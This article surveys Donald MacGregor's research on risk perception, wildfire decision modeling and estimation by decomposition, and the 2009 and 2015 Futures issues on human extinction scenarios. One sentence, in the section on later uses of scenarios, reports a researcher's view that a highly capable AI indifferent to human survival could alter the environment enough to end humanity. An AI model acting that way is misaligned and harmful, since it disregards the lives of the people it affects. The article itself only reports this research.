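# Donald MacGregor on human extinction scenarios and risk perception

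## MacGregor's career and the 2009 Futures issue on human extinction

Donald G. MacGregor is an American decision researcher who has studied how people judge risks and estimate quantities they do not know. In December 2009, he and Bruce Tonn edited a special issue on human extinction for *Futures*, a journal of policy, planning and futures studies. Human extinction means the death of every human being, so a war or plague that leaves survivors does not count, even if it kills billions. Neither does a collapse that ends industrial society but leaves people farming. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in explaining how such disasters could lead to the death of everyone who survived them.

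Several of the issue's contributors wrote scenarios, which are written accounts of how the future could unfold, not forecasts. MacGregor had instead come from research on risk perception, in which psychologists use surveys and experiments to study how dangerous people think something is.

### Decision Research and MacGregor-Bates

MacGregor did his research on risk perception while at Decision Research, an institute in Eugene, Oregon. The institute's staff page, *Paul Slovic, Ph.D*, lists the psychologist Paul Slovic as a founder and President. Slovic and his colleagues developed methods to describe risk perceptions and to measure their effects on individuals, industry and society. The institute's list of papers, *Reports & Presentations*, includes work by MacGregor from 1983 to 2001. In 1984 he wrote about public reaction to risk analysis for a workshop in Los Angeles. He later wrote with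 Slovic about imagery and feeling in decisions and about the retirement plans of baby boomers. The two also wrote with M. S. Race about how lay people and experts see planetary protection, the effort to keep spacecraft from carrying living things from one world to another. MacGregor was still in Eugene when he and Armstrong tested whether people estimate an unknown quantity better by estimating its parts, in *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994).

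By 2008 MacGregor was President of MacGregor-Bates, Inc., in Cottage Grove, Oregon. In *Decision Modeling for Analyzing Fire Action Outcomes*, MacGregor and González-Cabán (2008) describe a method for breaking a wildfire incident down into the decisions behind it. Armando González-Cabán was an economist at the US Forest Service, which published the work. Crews put out most fires on public land at an acre or two, but fewer than 1 percent grow into the very large fires that cost the most and sometimes kill people. Reviews of those large fires tend to concentrate on the incident itself rather than the decisions that led to it.

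They divide a fire's timeline, from ignition to containment, into "event-frames". Environmental frames describe what the fire and the weather did, and management frames describe what people did about it, such as ordering an evacuation or handing over command. For each frame, the analyst works out the goals, options, uncertainties and costs, first from the paperwork that every large fire generates and then from structured interviews with the people in charge. The method is based on decomposition, as are MacGregor's estimation experiments. Decomposition means breaking a problem that is too big to grasp into pieces, working on the pieces, and putting them back together.

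One of their two cases was the Fork Fire in northern California, which a discarded cigarette had probably started. It was first reported at 9:30 p.m. on 11 August 1996. Firefighters took more than an hour to cross the rugged ground and found about two acres burning. Around 4 a.m. a storm cell drove the fire past 100 acres. Soon after 5 a.m. managers called for a top-level management team, which arrived at about 5 p.m. The fire covered 21,000 acres by 16 August and 69,000 by 18 August, and had burned 82,980 acres by the time crews contained it on 28 August. MacGregor and González-Cabán wrote that fire grows continuously and exponentially while management moves in steps, and that what local staff know about the ground can fail to reach the incoming team.

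The other case, the Old Fire of October 2003 in southern California, is more directly relevant to scenarios because managers had imagined even the extreme case beforehand and decided how they would respond. MacGregor and González-Cabán call such choices legacy decisions, and suggest thinking of fires like this one as "normal catastrophes". They also found that a worst-case scenario can dramatically affect later decisions, although fire managers had no standard way of constructing one. *Decision modeling for fire incident analysis* (MacGregor and González-Cabán, 2009), published in the same year as the extinction issue, again includes worst-case analysis among the critical points. These findings are based on two fires, which the researchers picked because the documents and the people were easy to reach, and they did not try to grade the decisions. The study demonstrates a method, but a much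 larger set of fires would be needed to learn how often worst-case scenarios lead to good or bad decisions.

In an earlier conference paper, *An Event-Frame Model for Decomposition and Reconstruction of Large-Fire Decision Processes*, MacGregor and Gonzalez-Caban warned that investigators tend to work backwards from the damage and give most weight to the causes nearest to it. Their example was the failure of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The original analysis focused on engineering, but Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's later and wider analysis found decisions in the organisation that had changed the chances of failure well before anything broke. The writer of an extinction scenario works forward from the present to an outcome nobody has seen, and has no evidence from the event to check the scenario against.

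MacGregor continued to work on wildfire after 2009. In *Risk management*, Thompson, MacGregor and Calkin (2016) adapted the general literature on managing risk into a guide for the Forest Service and the fire community.

### Why extinction has no case record

In the fire work, a risk has three components: an event that could happen, the likelihood that it will, and the consequences if it does. For human extinction, the consequences are given by definition and a scenario writer can supply the event, but evidence for the likelihood is lacking. Wildfire analysts can count thousands of fires every year, but nobody will ever have a past human extinction to count, because anyone counting belongs to a species that has survived so far.

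Even allowing for that bias, the long survival of the species limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes can be. If eruptions or asteroid impacts capable of ending humanity happened every few thousand years, people would probably not have lasted some 300,000 years. This argument doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, which were 64 years old in 2009, or to engineered organisms, which were newer. For those, researchers must rely on careful storytelling and indirect evidence, such as the extinction of other species or disasters people have survived.

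MacGregor's co-editor, Tonn, had come to the subject through ethics. Tonn (2007) argued in *Futures sustainability* that humans are the best bet for life on Earth unless the chance that a new intelligent species would evolve after them and then escape extinction is greater than the chance that humans escape it. Three months before the special issue, *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) used obligations of fairness, unfinished business and keeping options open to put figures on the acceptable risk of extinction.

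### The special issue

The issue takes up about a hundred pages of *Futures*, volume 41, number 10. The editors opened it with *Are we doomed?* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009), and the contributors addressed that question using quite different kinds of material.

Carpenter and Bishop (2009) come closest to providing a case record in *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events*. They reviewed the evidence and speculation about what caused prehistoric extinctions, along with historical catastrophes and the recent loss of species, to identify the kinds of interwoven events that it would take to end humanity. But none of the animals that died out in the prehistoric mass extinctions could make clothing or light fires against the cold, or work out what was killing them. Past extinctions are therefore useful for identifying causes and how they interact, but much less useful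 for judging whether people would die out.

In *World on fire*, Morgan (2009) describes two human-made dangers, which he calls fires. One is the stock of tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, with automated alert systems that allow a launch on warning of an attack. The other is runaway global warming. He also examines the obstacles to even the first steps against them. His subtitle refers to the destruction of civilisation but only the "possible" extinction of the human race, since a reader who finds the destruction of civilisation quite believable can still ask what happens to the survivors.

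Coates (2009), in *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth*, tried to make such dangers comparable. He built a scale of devastation based on numbers of deaths, set it within a timeline from the present to the end of the Earth, and added a list of questions for policymakers. He thought that events like the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been hyped, and that people had given too little thought to when catastrophes from space might come and how to prepare for them. A scale of deaths also shows how far even an enormous disaster falls short of extinction. The world held about 6.8 billion people in 2009, so a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of them would have left 680,000 alive.

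Each of the full scenarios has to deal with those people. Tonn and MacGregor (2009), in *A singular chain of events*, used successive disasters. In *The seventh mass extinction*, which builds on Carpenter and Bishop's own earlier review, extinction takes about seventy years (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009). Warming brings famine, flooding and wars over resources, terrorism grows, and a series of lethal engineered organisms gets loose. An impact then causes earthquakes, tsunamis and eventually glaciation. Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, started from the view that people are much harder to wipe out than is usually supposed, and that almost no single event short of the planet bursting would do it. She therefore combined connected and independent events, made worse by human failings such as apathy and inefficiency. Jones (2009), in *Gaia bites back*, used only warming. Human and planetary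 feedback loops reinforce each other until the Earth settles at a new temperature, below the boiling point of water but above what humans can survive.

| Scenario | Cause | Time span | Disasters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Bishop | Warming, engineered organisms, an impact | 2010 to about 2080 | Three in succession |
| Goux-Baudiment | Climate change and other present trends, with a poor human response | 150 years | Several, some linked and some independent |
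| Jones | Runaway warming through linked feedback loops | About 500 years | One continuing process |

The time spans are a poor guide to when anything might happen. Goux-Baudiment admits that 150 years can look unrealistically short. She chose it so she could build on current facts and trends, without new technology or a radical break, and she says that fifty years more or less would make no difference to the story.

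The number of disasters is more informative, because it shows what each writer had to assume. Jones needs only one process because a lethal temperature everywhere leaves survivors nowhere to go. His society does not have to weaken first, and human progress could continue almost until the end. But this requires a very strong assumption about the climate, and only climate science can determine whether the Earth could reach such a state in five centuries. Carpenter and Bishop rely more on coincidence, so no single disaster in their scenario has to be as severe. Resource wars might well make terrorism more likely, and terrorism might make the release of an engineered organism more likely, but nothing that people do to each other makes an impact more likely. The earlier disasters can, however, change how many people are left when it comes and what they can still do about it.

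Extinction scenarios are hard to compare when writers choose their own causes and dates. Lopes and colleagues (2009), in *Human extinction scenario frameworks*, contributed a framework for writing them and argued that the exercise is useful because people who think about catastrophe beforehand can still change course. MacGregor had found the same lack of a common procedure among fire managers, although they, unlike writers of extinction scenarios, can compare a worst case with the fire that follows.

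The oldest scenario in the issue comes from Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague empties the world during the twenty-first century. Only the narrator is still alive at the end, so the extinction is not quite complete. Tonn and Tonn (2009) summarised the novel in *A literary human extinction scenario* and used it to introduce the history of apocalyptic writing and its relation to modern futures studies. In another paper in the issue, *Beliefs about human extinction*, Tonn (2009) analysed a web survey of the public's views.

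According to a machine-written summary in an online bibliography, the editors' answer to their question was that killing the last of humanity would be difficult, but that separate risks might combine in some unlikely way to do it. Goux-Baudiment says much the same in her abstract. Their agreement has some value as expert judgment about how resilient people are, but it is weaker evidence that combined risks are the real danger, because anyone who writes an extinction scenario and finds that one disaster leaves survivors will naturally add another.

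### The 2015 issue

Tonn returned to the subject in *Futures* six years later with a new co-editor, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum and Tonn (2015), in *Introduction*, cite the 2009 issue among earlier collections in the field and explain why their own has a different aim. They thought most of the literature had dealt with the moral importance of catastrophic threats, their size and the difficulty of estimating their probabilities. Far less of it treated how to respond to them as a single field of research. Baum and Tonn put out an open call for papers on confronting the threats and chose papers for their quality, without trying to cover all topics evenly.

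The resulting mixed collection opens with a survey by Randle and Eckersley in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, where 39 percent of participants put the chance that humans "will be wiped out in the next 100 years" at 30 percent or more. Three papers concern computing, which none of the causes in the table above involve. Majot and Yampolskiy consider governments that could break current encryption with quantum computers. Ćirković connects the threat from advanced artificial intelligence with world government and with the idea that humanity lives in a simulation. Brundage reviews the book *Superintelligence* and largely agrees with its warning about advanced AI. Baum surveys ways to reduce the danger of nuclear winter, and Haqq-Misra considers enlarging the ice caps over thousands of years to stabilize the climate.

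The papers on survival deal with what happens to the people a disaster leaves alive, a problem the scenario writers had approached from the opposite direction. Denkenberger and Pearce asked how to feed everyone if farming failed worldwide. They proposed growing mushrooms on felled trees and edible bacteria on natural gas, and calculated that these foods could keep everyone alive for at least five years in all but the most extreme catastrophes. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra designed refuges underground, under water or in space that could run without any contact with the Earth's surface.

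Beckstead doubted that refuges were worth the money. He pointed out that some isolated populations already exist, and that many catastrophes would either leave so many survivors that a refuge made no difference or kill the people inside it too. A refuge would help only in a disaster between these extremes, and even then he expected other measures to be better value. The designers had shown that refuges might be feasible but had not compared their cost with that of anything else, so the two papers do not flatly contradict each other. Baum and Tonn did not try to settle the matter, and wrote that the research so far allowed "only crude generalizations" about which actions would work best.

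## "A singular chain of events": extinction by successive disasters

Tonn and MacGregor's scenario for the 2009 issue fills nine pages and covers almost a thousand years. It has three blocks of events. In the first, disasters severely reduce the human population within a few years. In the second, civilization and its technology regress, and more people die. In the third, global environmental events strike the remaining people, who are by then unprepared to handle them. The last human dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000.

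Tonn and MacGregor's scenario is a chain of disasters, each of which leaves people less able to survive the next. In their abstract, they do not name the disasters in the first block, the technologies that disappear in the second or the cause of the asphyxiation. But much of the argument depends on the order of the blocks, and many different disasters would fit it. An industrial society could respond to a dangerous change in its environment by shipping food, filtering air or building shelters. The same change might kill people who had lost the factories needed to do this and no longer knew how to rebuild them.

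### Why one disaster leaves survivors

A single disaster would have to reach people in very different places to end the human species. The physicist Willard Wells listed some of these places in *Apocalypse When?* (2009): subway tunnels under big cities, Tibetan mountains, remote South Pacific islands, and McMurdo Station in Antarctica, which keeps supplies for long isolation. Governments also have bunkers for their leaders, and nuclear submarines can stay underwater for months.

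No refuge is safe from everything, however. The islands in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* suit different types of risk, timings and budgets. In *The Case for Survival Colonies*, Wells advises would-be colonists to gamble on the hazards that best match their resources, because they cannot prepare for all of them. One of his two examples is a colony in the far south, where cold ocean would keep it cool as the planet warmed and atmospheric circulation would shield it from the fallout of a Northern Hemisphere war. The other, for surviving contaminated air, is a sealed city building that needs filters, an airlock, protective suits and possibly an expensive laboratory to prepare the filters and test the air outside.

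The southern colony might survive a nuclear war but have no defence against bad air, since nobody would be left to manufacture filters. Asphyxiation therefore makes sense as the end of a chain. People cannot store much air or escape a global atmosphere, and almost every way to protect their breathing depends on technology that is lost in Tonn and MacGregor's second block.

Wells himself thought that a collapse would make extinction less likely. Popescu (2009), in a campus news article also called *Apocalypse When?*, reported a talk in which Wells argued that a near-extinction event killing billions "will probably rescue our species from extinction", because it would destroy the technology that people could otherwise use to kill everyone. He also estimated that extinction is about a third as likely as the collapse of civilization. His statistical method compares humanity's survival with that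 of businesses and stage productions, which is weak evidence for this estimate.

Wells's argument about technology is stronger than his numbers. People who have lost their laboratories cannot engineer a virus, so a collapse would remove some dangers. It would not stop an asteroid, and it would take away the telescopes and rockets that might have helped. Tonn and MacGregor put environmental events in their last block, where Wells's point has less force but still applies in part, because a collapse would also end most industrial pollution. If people caused the final environmental change, they must have pushed it far enough before the collapse for it to continue without them.

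### The probability of a chain

Call the first disaster A, the loss of civilization B and the final environmental blow C. The chance that all three happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second term is the chance of losing civilization given that the first disaster has happened, and the third is the chance that the final disaster kills everyone given that both earlier events have happened. If the three terms were, for example, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

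That is the chance of one particular chain. If there were fifty chains with the same probability, and no two of them could both happen, the total would be 0.005, or 1 in 200. A single chain could also reach 0.005 if the first disaster gave civilization an even chance of collapsing and the collapse raised the chance of a final, fatal disaster to 0.1 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005). Chains often overlap, though. If ten of them begin with the same nuclear war, adding their probabilities can count the same events more than once, so it is safer to estimate the chance of the war once and then the chance of extinction by any route after it.

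Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some of these claims came from multiplying the probabilities of successive events. Martin Hellman used four such events to estimate the chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lipsitch and Inglesby combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure to estimate the chance that research on modified influenza would start a pandemic. Fouchier used the same method, but his estimate differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

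Their chain had only two links, and it concerned laboratories that exist and accidents that have precedents. Tonn and MacGregor's chain has three blocks, each of which might contain several events, and the last block has no precedent. MacGregor had tested the multiplication of estimated parts in experiments where he could check the results against known answers, which isn't possible for this chain.

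Humanity's survival record helps somewhat in estimating the last link. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. Over the 991 years from 2009 to 3000, that comes to less than about 1 in 880. The people in this record mostly had stone tools and lived in small groups, so they resemble the survivors of a collapse more than they resemble people today. Replacing 0.01 with 1 in 880 in the illustration lowers the chance of the whole chain to about 1 in 88,000.

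This estimate may be too low. Seth Baum has warned that it leaves out how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. Survivors raised on supermarket food would also know far less about living off the land than a prehistoric band did. The third link becomes much more likely if people have damaged the environment, or if the collapse leaves them more helpless than their distant ancestors.

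### The conjunction effect

A chain of events can never be more probable than its first event alone, because the chain can't happen without that event, but readers may feel otherwise. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction effect, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed one that it includes. In one experiment they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent, and the second group's was 0.47 percent.

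A break in relations after an invasion is a special case of a break in relations, so it cannot be more likely. The analysts found the break easier to believe because the invasion gave a reason for it. Extinction scenarios are full of such reasons. "Everyone will die by the year 3000" sounds far-fetched, but a story in which war destroys the cities, the survivors forget how to make filters and the air turns bad may sound fairly sensible, even though each added step makes that exact story less likely.

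A defender can reply that Tonn and MacGregor describe how extinction *could* happen rather than forecast how it will, and that this requires only a sequence of events with no impossible step. This seems right, so a low probability for their particular chain does not refute them. A good scenario can also give readers a sound reason to raise their estimate of the probability of extinction, by showing a route they had not considered. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen, and reading several different scenarios might correct that. But it would be a mistake to treat the higher estimate as a reason to expect this particular war and collapse.

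### Whether survivors would recover

The chain leads to extinction only if the survivors are still weak when the environmental events arrive. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a catastrophe that cuts the population by 99.99 percent, to about 800,000, wrecks much of the world's infrastructure and temporarily changes the climate. Its author still thinks extinction fairly unlikely, and expects hundreds of thousands of people to live on leftover food and supplies while they work out how to farm and fish by traditional methods. Radioactive fallout would add to the deaths but would not kill everyone.

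These are one writer's judgments, supported by some rough arithmetic. They also cover only a few decades, while Tonn and MacGregor give their survivors centuries in which something else can go wrong. A partial historical comparison is the epidemics brought by Europeans, which killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Indigenous peoples survived even though colonists were also taking their land, which makes the case closer to a succession of disasters than a plague alone would be. But a 90 percent loss is much less severe than a 99.99 percent loss, and the climate stayed fit for farming.

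The survivors' prospects would improve with time. Wells thought that an isolated colony needed at least 100 members to have enough genetic diversity, and 800,000 people could form thousands of colonies of that size. For illustration, if their population grew by half a percent a year, it would exceed 100 million after a thousand years. They would start with domesticated crops, scrap metal and some books, none of which the first farmers had.

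The scenario therefore has a timing problem. If centuries pass between the collapse and the environmental events, the survivors have a good chance to recover. If only decades pass, they will still be weak, but a global natural disaster is very unlikely in so short a period. For instance, the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. The chain is most believable when its disasters share a cause, such as a war that destroys industry and disrupts the climate, or human-caused warming that begins before the collapse and continues for centuries after it.

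### Whether the air could become unbreathable

People could asphyxiate from a lack of oxygen, or from a gas that poisons them or displaces the oxygen they need. The first possibility is much easier to check. Oxygen makes up about 20.95 percent of dry air, and its share is falling by roughly 4 parts per million a year, mainly because people burn fossil fuels. At that rate it would still be about 20.55 percent in the year 3000. Climbing a hill of about 160 metres reduces the oxygen in each breath by the same amount.

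Some people live permanently at around 5,000 metres, where each breath contains little more than half as much oxygen as at sea level. At the present rate, the world's oxygen would take about 26,000 years to fall by half. Even under one projection of accelerating loss, people could breathe without protection for about 3,600 years, and the loss could not keep accelerating for that long, because burning all the known reserves of fossil fuel would use up only a few percent of the oxygen. Tonn and MacGregor's second block makes this ending even less plausible, since a civilization that has lost its technology has also stopped burning most of that fuel.

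The science news site IFLScience reported research suggesting that warming of 5 to 6 °C could stop plankton in the sea from producing oxygen, and called the outcome unlikely. Plankton produce a large share of the world's oxygen, but if they stopped, everyone would starve long before suffocating, because the air holds an enormous reserve. Even if all photosynthesis stopped, animals and microbes would use only something like 1 percent of that reserve before they ran out of plant and animal matter to consume.

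A poisonous gas is harder to rule out. Wells imagined industrial chemicals causing plankton to mutate into a form that spreads through the oceans and gives off toxic vapour. He noted that some plankton are already toxic and that plants have changed the atmosphere before by adding oxygen. He gave no evidence that such a mutation could occur, but offered it as a hazard that planners would almost surely overlook. Some geologists have suggested that oceans short of oxygen gave off poisonous hydrogen sulphide during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. The environmental changes then probably took thousands of years, which is slow for a scenario that has to finish by the year 3000. A lethal gas would also have to stay concentrated everywhere at once, including on high ground and windy islands.

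So the measured decline in oxygen counts heavily against one reading of the ending but is irrelevant to the other. The broader idea of a final environmental disaster doesn't depend on either reading, because heat or famine could replace bad air as the cause.

### Later uses of extinction scenarios

Four years after the special issue, Tonn returned to scenarios as something that could help estimate the risk of extinction. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, observed that researchers and commissions had called this risk high without using a rigorous method suited to estimating it. They assessed seven methods. In the simplest, an analyst asks experts for a probability. Another uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events joined by arrows, with a conditional probability for each event given those that lead to it. A network can include many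 overlapping chains of events, so it avoids the double counting that results from simply adding their probabilities.

A third method gives experts extinction scenarios as anchors, or reference points, for their estimates. Tonn and Stiefel compared the methods on effort, transparency and accuracy in other fields, among other criteria, and recommended combining them. Anchors could help because an expert on volcanoes may never have thought about how a collapse of trade would affect the survivors of an eruption. But once an expert uses a scenario to estimate a probability, it can no longer be defended on the grounds that it isn't a forecast. The conjunction effect might raise the estimate, and people generally adjust too little from the starting point they are given. Researchers could test for this by giving some experts extinction scenarios and others equally detailed stories of recovery. If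 the two groups' estimates differed widely, they would depend heavily on which stories the experts had read.

Beard and colleagues endorsed most of the recommendations in Tonn and Stiefel's paper. They rated methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers, and found no single best method. They wanted researchers to use structured expert judgment more, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. This could reduce the influence of any one vivid story, although a group that has read the same story could still share the same bias. Beard and colleagues also complained that people who study these risks often repeat figures from badly conducted exercises when better ones exist.

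Other writers have also described extinction as the result of a chain of events. In a scenario published by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, technology, finance and prosperity grow exponentially for nearly thirty years, while disasters use up resources and set nations against each other. A blast from an "X factor surrounding a new energy technology" then causes a global contraction, which escalates into extinction around 2075. This takes decades, rather than the centuries over which Tonn and MacGregor's survivors decline. The faster timetable leaves less room for recovery, but it makes the scenario depend mostly on the unexplained blast and the escalation after it. An expert could hardly estimate the probability of the X factor without knowing what it is.

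ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed the evidence on individual causes and found that many could produce a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to kill everyone alone. One exception is AI, which he treats as the danger most directly linked to extinction. A highly capable system that was indifferent to human survival might alter the environment on a scale that reached every refuge, though many research leaders think this very unlikely. He takes combinations of most other causes seriously. In his example, which follows the same logic as the 2009 scenario, a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to muster the resources to deflect an asteroid. He still considers extinction "a very high bar" for several threats together, and says the likelihood of such complex scenarios is hard to estimate.

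## Experiments on estimating a quantity by its parts

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of disasters is a special case of judgmental decomposition, in which a person estimates a quantity they don't know offhand by writing it as a product of parts, estimating each part and multiplying the estimates. MacGregor had been testing this method since the 1980s on quantities whose true values he could look up.

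The number of people who work in a country's hospitals, for example, equals the number of hospitals times their average staff. Suppose a country has 5,000 hospitals with an average staff of 800, which makes 4 million workers. Someone who guesses 10,000 hospitals and an average staff of 533 has overestimated the first part by a factor of 2 and underestimated the second by a factor of 1.5. The errors partly cancel, so the resulting estimate of 5.33 million is only 1.33 times the true figure. If they had guessed an average staff of 1,200 instead, both guesses would have been too high, and the estimate of 12 million would have been three times the true figure.

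The error ratio is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate has an error ratio of 1, and an estimate ten times too low or ten times too high has an error ratio of 10.

Whether multiplying the parts helps depends on how accurate the direct guess would have been. Someone who would have guessed 400,000 hospital workers, an error ratio of 10, gets closer even with the product of 12 million. But if the direct guess would have been 5 million, an error ratio of 1.25, multiplying gives a slightly worse estimate even when the errors cancel.

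More parts give errors more chances to cancel, but each part also adds its own error. Multiplying three parts that are each off by a factor of 2 gives a result that is off by a factor of 8 if all the errors run in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). The method therefore needs a quantity that is hard to estimate as a whole, parts that are easier to estimate, and errors that do not tend to run in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong set out these conditions in 1994, after two earlier studies had made decomposition look safe for almost any estimate.

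### The experiments of 1975 and 1988

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. On three problems with very large and uncertain answers, the median error ratio was 18.0 for direct guesses and 5.7 for estimates by parts.

A misprint in that paper shows how poorly people judge such numbers. One problem concerned cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station, and the paper gave the total as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong recall that other writers repeated the figure without questioning it. Dividing it by the US population would have exposed the mistake, because the result is about 300 cards per person.

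MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) wanted to know how much help people need. In *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* they asked 16 questions, including how many people work in American hospitals, and gave five groups different amounts of structure:

- One group received a complete algorithm, estimated every part and combined the parts as instructed.
- Another estimated the same parts but had no instructions for combining them, and then estimated the answer.
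- Another listed the factors they thought relevant, estimated each one and then estimated the answer.
- Another only listed the factors before answering.
- The last group had no help.

Accuracy and agreement between people generally improved with the amount of structure. But the experimenters had written the algorithms, and someone facing a real problem has to invent one. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to write their own algorithms, which they used to check an answer that the researchers gave them. The trainees could write complete and useful algorithms, but even a well-structured one could give a seriously biased result if the facts in it were wrong.

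Estimating by parts reduced error on average in the 1988 study, but its effect differed sharply between problems. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed the data and picked out six quantities that ran to more than seven digits and on which people disagreed widely, such as the number of cigarettes or the volume of mail. For these, the error ratio fell from 99.3 for direct estimates to 3.0 for estimates by parts. For five smaller quantities that people largely agreed about, including the number of hospital employees, it rose from 1.8 to 2.3.

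These ratios compare the truth with a group's average estimate, not with each person's. Averaging removes much of the scatter between people, so most of the group must have shared the error behind a ratio of 99.3. The reanalysis was a weaker test of when decomposition works, because MacGregor and Armstrong drew the line between large and small after the data were collected, partly to divide the problems fairly evenly. They needed new problems and new participants to test it properly.

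### The 1994 experiment

They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities directly or by parts. The ten quantities came from almanacs and fact books. People who estimated directly answered every problem in their session, while those who worked by parts had time for only half. Between 30 and 65 people answered each version of a problem, and the error ratios below are geometric means across those respondents.

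| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
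| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and pants were small enough to be due to chance. It increased the error on three of the four small quantities.

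MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as about twenty-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing is the more natural way to compare ratios, and it gives a median gain of about fourfold. Even that depends heavily on the area of the United States, a seven-digit number that counted as large because MacGregor and Armstrong had lowered their threshold from eight digits to seven before the experiment. Without it, the median gain is less than twofold. The improvements for car accidents and wheat are too big to dismiss, but six problems are too few to support a general figure.

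The worst result, for Argentine immigrants, came from a calculation that included the population of the United States. Participants had to estimate a nine-digit number to reach a four-digit one, and their median estimate of the population was off by a factor of 1.97. An analyst would look up the population. But a twofold error can't account for an error ratio of 47, so most of the error must have come from the other parts.

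Decomposition also did not make close answers more common. Across all ten problems, 10.9 percent of direct estimates and 9.0 percent of estimates by parts fell within 10 percent of the truth. Participants had expected 38.9 and 32.6 percent, respectively. Working by parts made people a little less overconfident and kept many of them from making enormous errors on large quantities, but it would be of little help to someone who needs a precise figure.

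### Rules for use

MacGregor and Armstrong turned their results into a procedure. The analyst first asks people how much they know about the quantity. If they know little, about 20 of them make trial estimates. The analyst considers decomposition if the top quarter of those estimates averages seven digits or more. The analyst then compares the spread of the direct estimates with that of the estimates by parts, and keeps the direct approach if its spread is narrower.

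Their own data show a weakness in the last step. The middle half of the direct estimates for car accidents ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, all far below the true 24.1 million. Estimates by parts ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million. Because the direct estimates agreed more closely with one another, the procedure would have kept them and missed the experiment's largest gain in accuracy.

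MacGregor gives broader advice in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, his chapter in Armstrong's handbook *Principles of Forecasting* (2001). He recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in an unfamiliar unit, and only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. He also covers segmentation, in which the parts are added instead of multiplied, as when a company forecasts its sales region by region. Errors in the same direction distort a product more than a sum. If three estimates are each 20 percent too high, their sum is also 20 percent too high, but their product is 73 percent too high.

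The chapter also advises collecting several estimates and combining them, and trying more than one way of dividing the same problem. MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1991) had people estimate a quantity by different methods and then settle on a final figure. MacGregor and Armstrong report that participants tended to average, and their revised estimates generally fell between the two they started with. Averaging works well when one estimate is too high and the other too low, but when both are too low, the average is less accurate than the better estimate. For example, if the truth is 10 million, a direct guess gives 100,000 and an estimate by parts gives 3.3 million, the average is 1.7 million. That is nearly six times too low, while the estimate by parts was only three times too low.

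### Later tests

Recent studies have often combined decomposition with this kind of averaging. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* applies decomposition to groups that discuss a question before agreeing on an estimate, and reports that this makes their estimates more accurate. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, studied individuals combining their own estimates. In an established technique, a person makes a guess, rejects it, makes another and merges the two. Gomilsek and colleagues had people solve subtasks and combine the answers, as the physicist Enrico Fermi did when he estimated the power of the first nuclear test, and found that this can also help.

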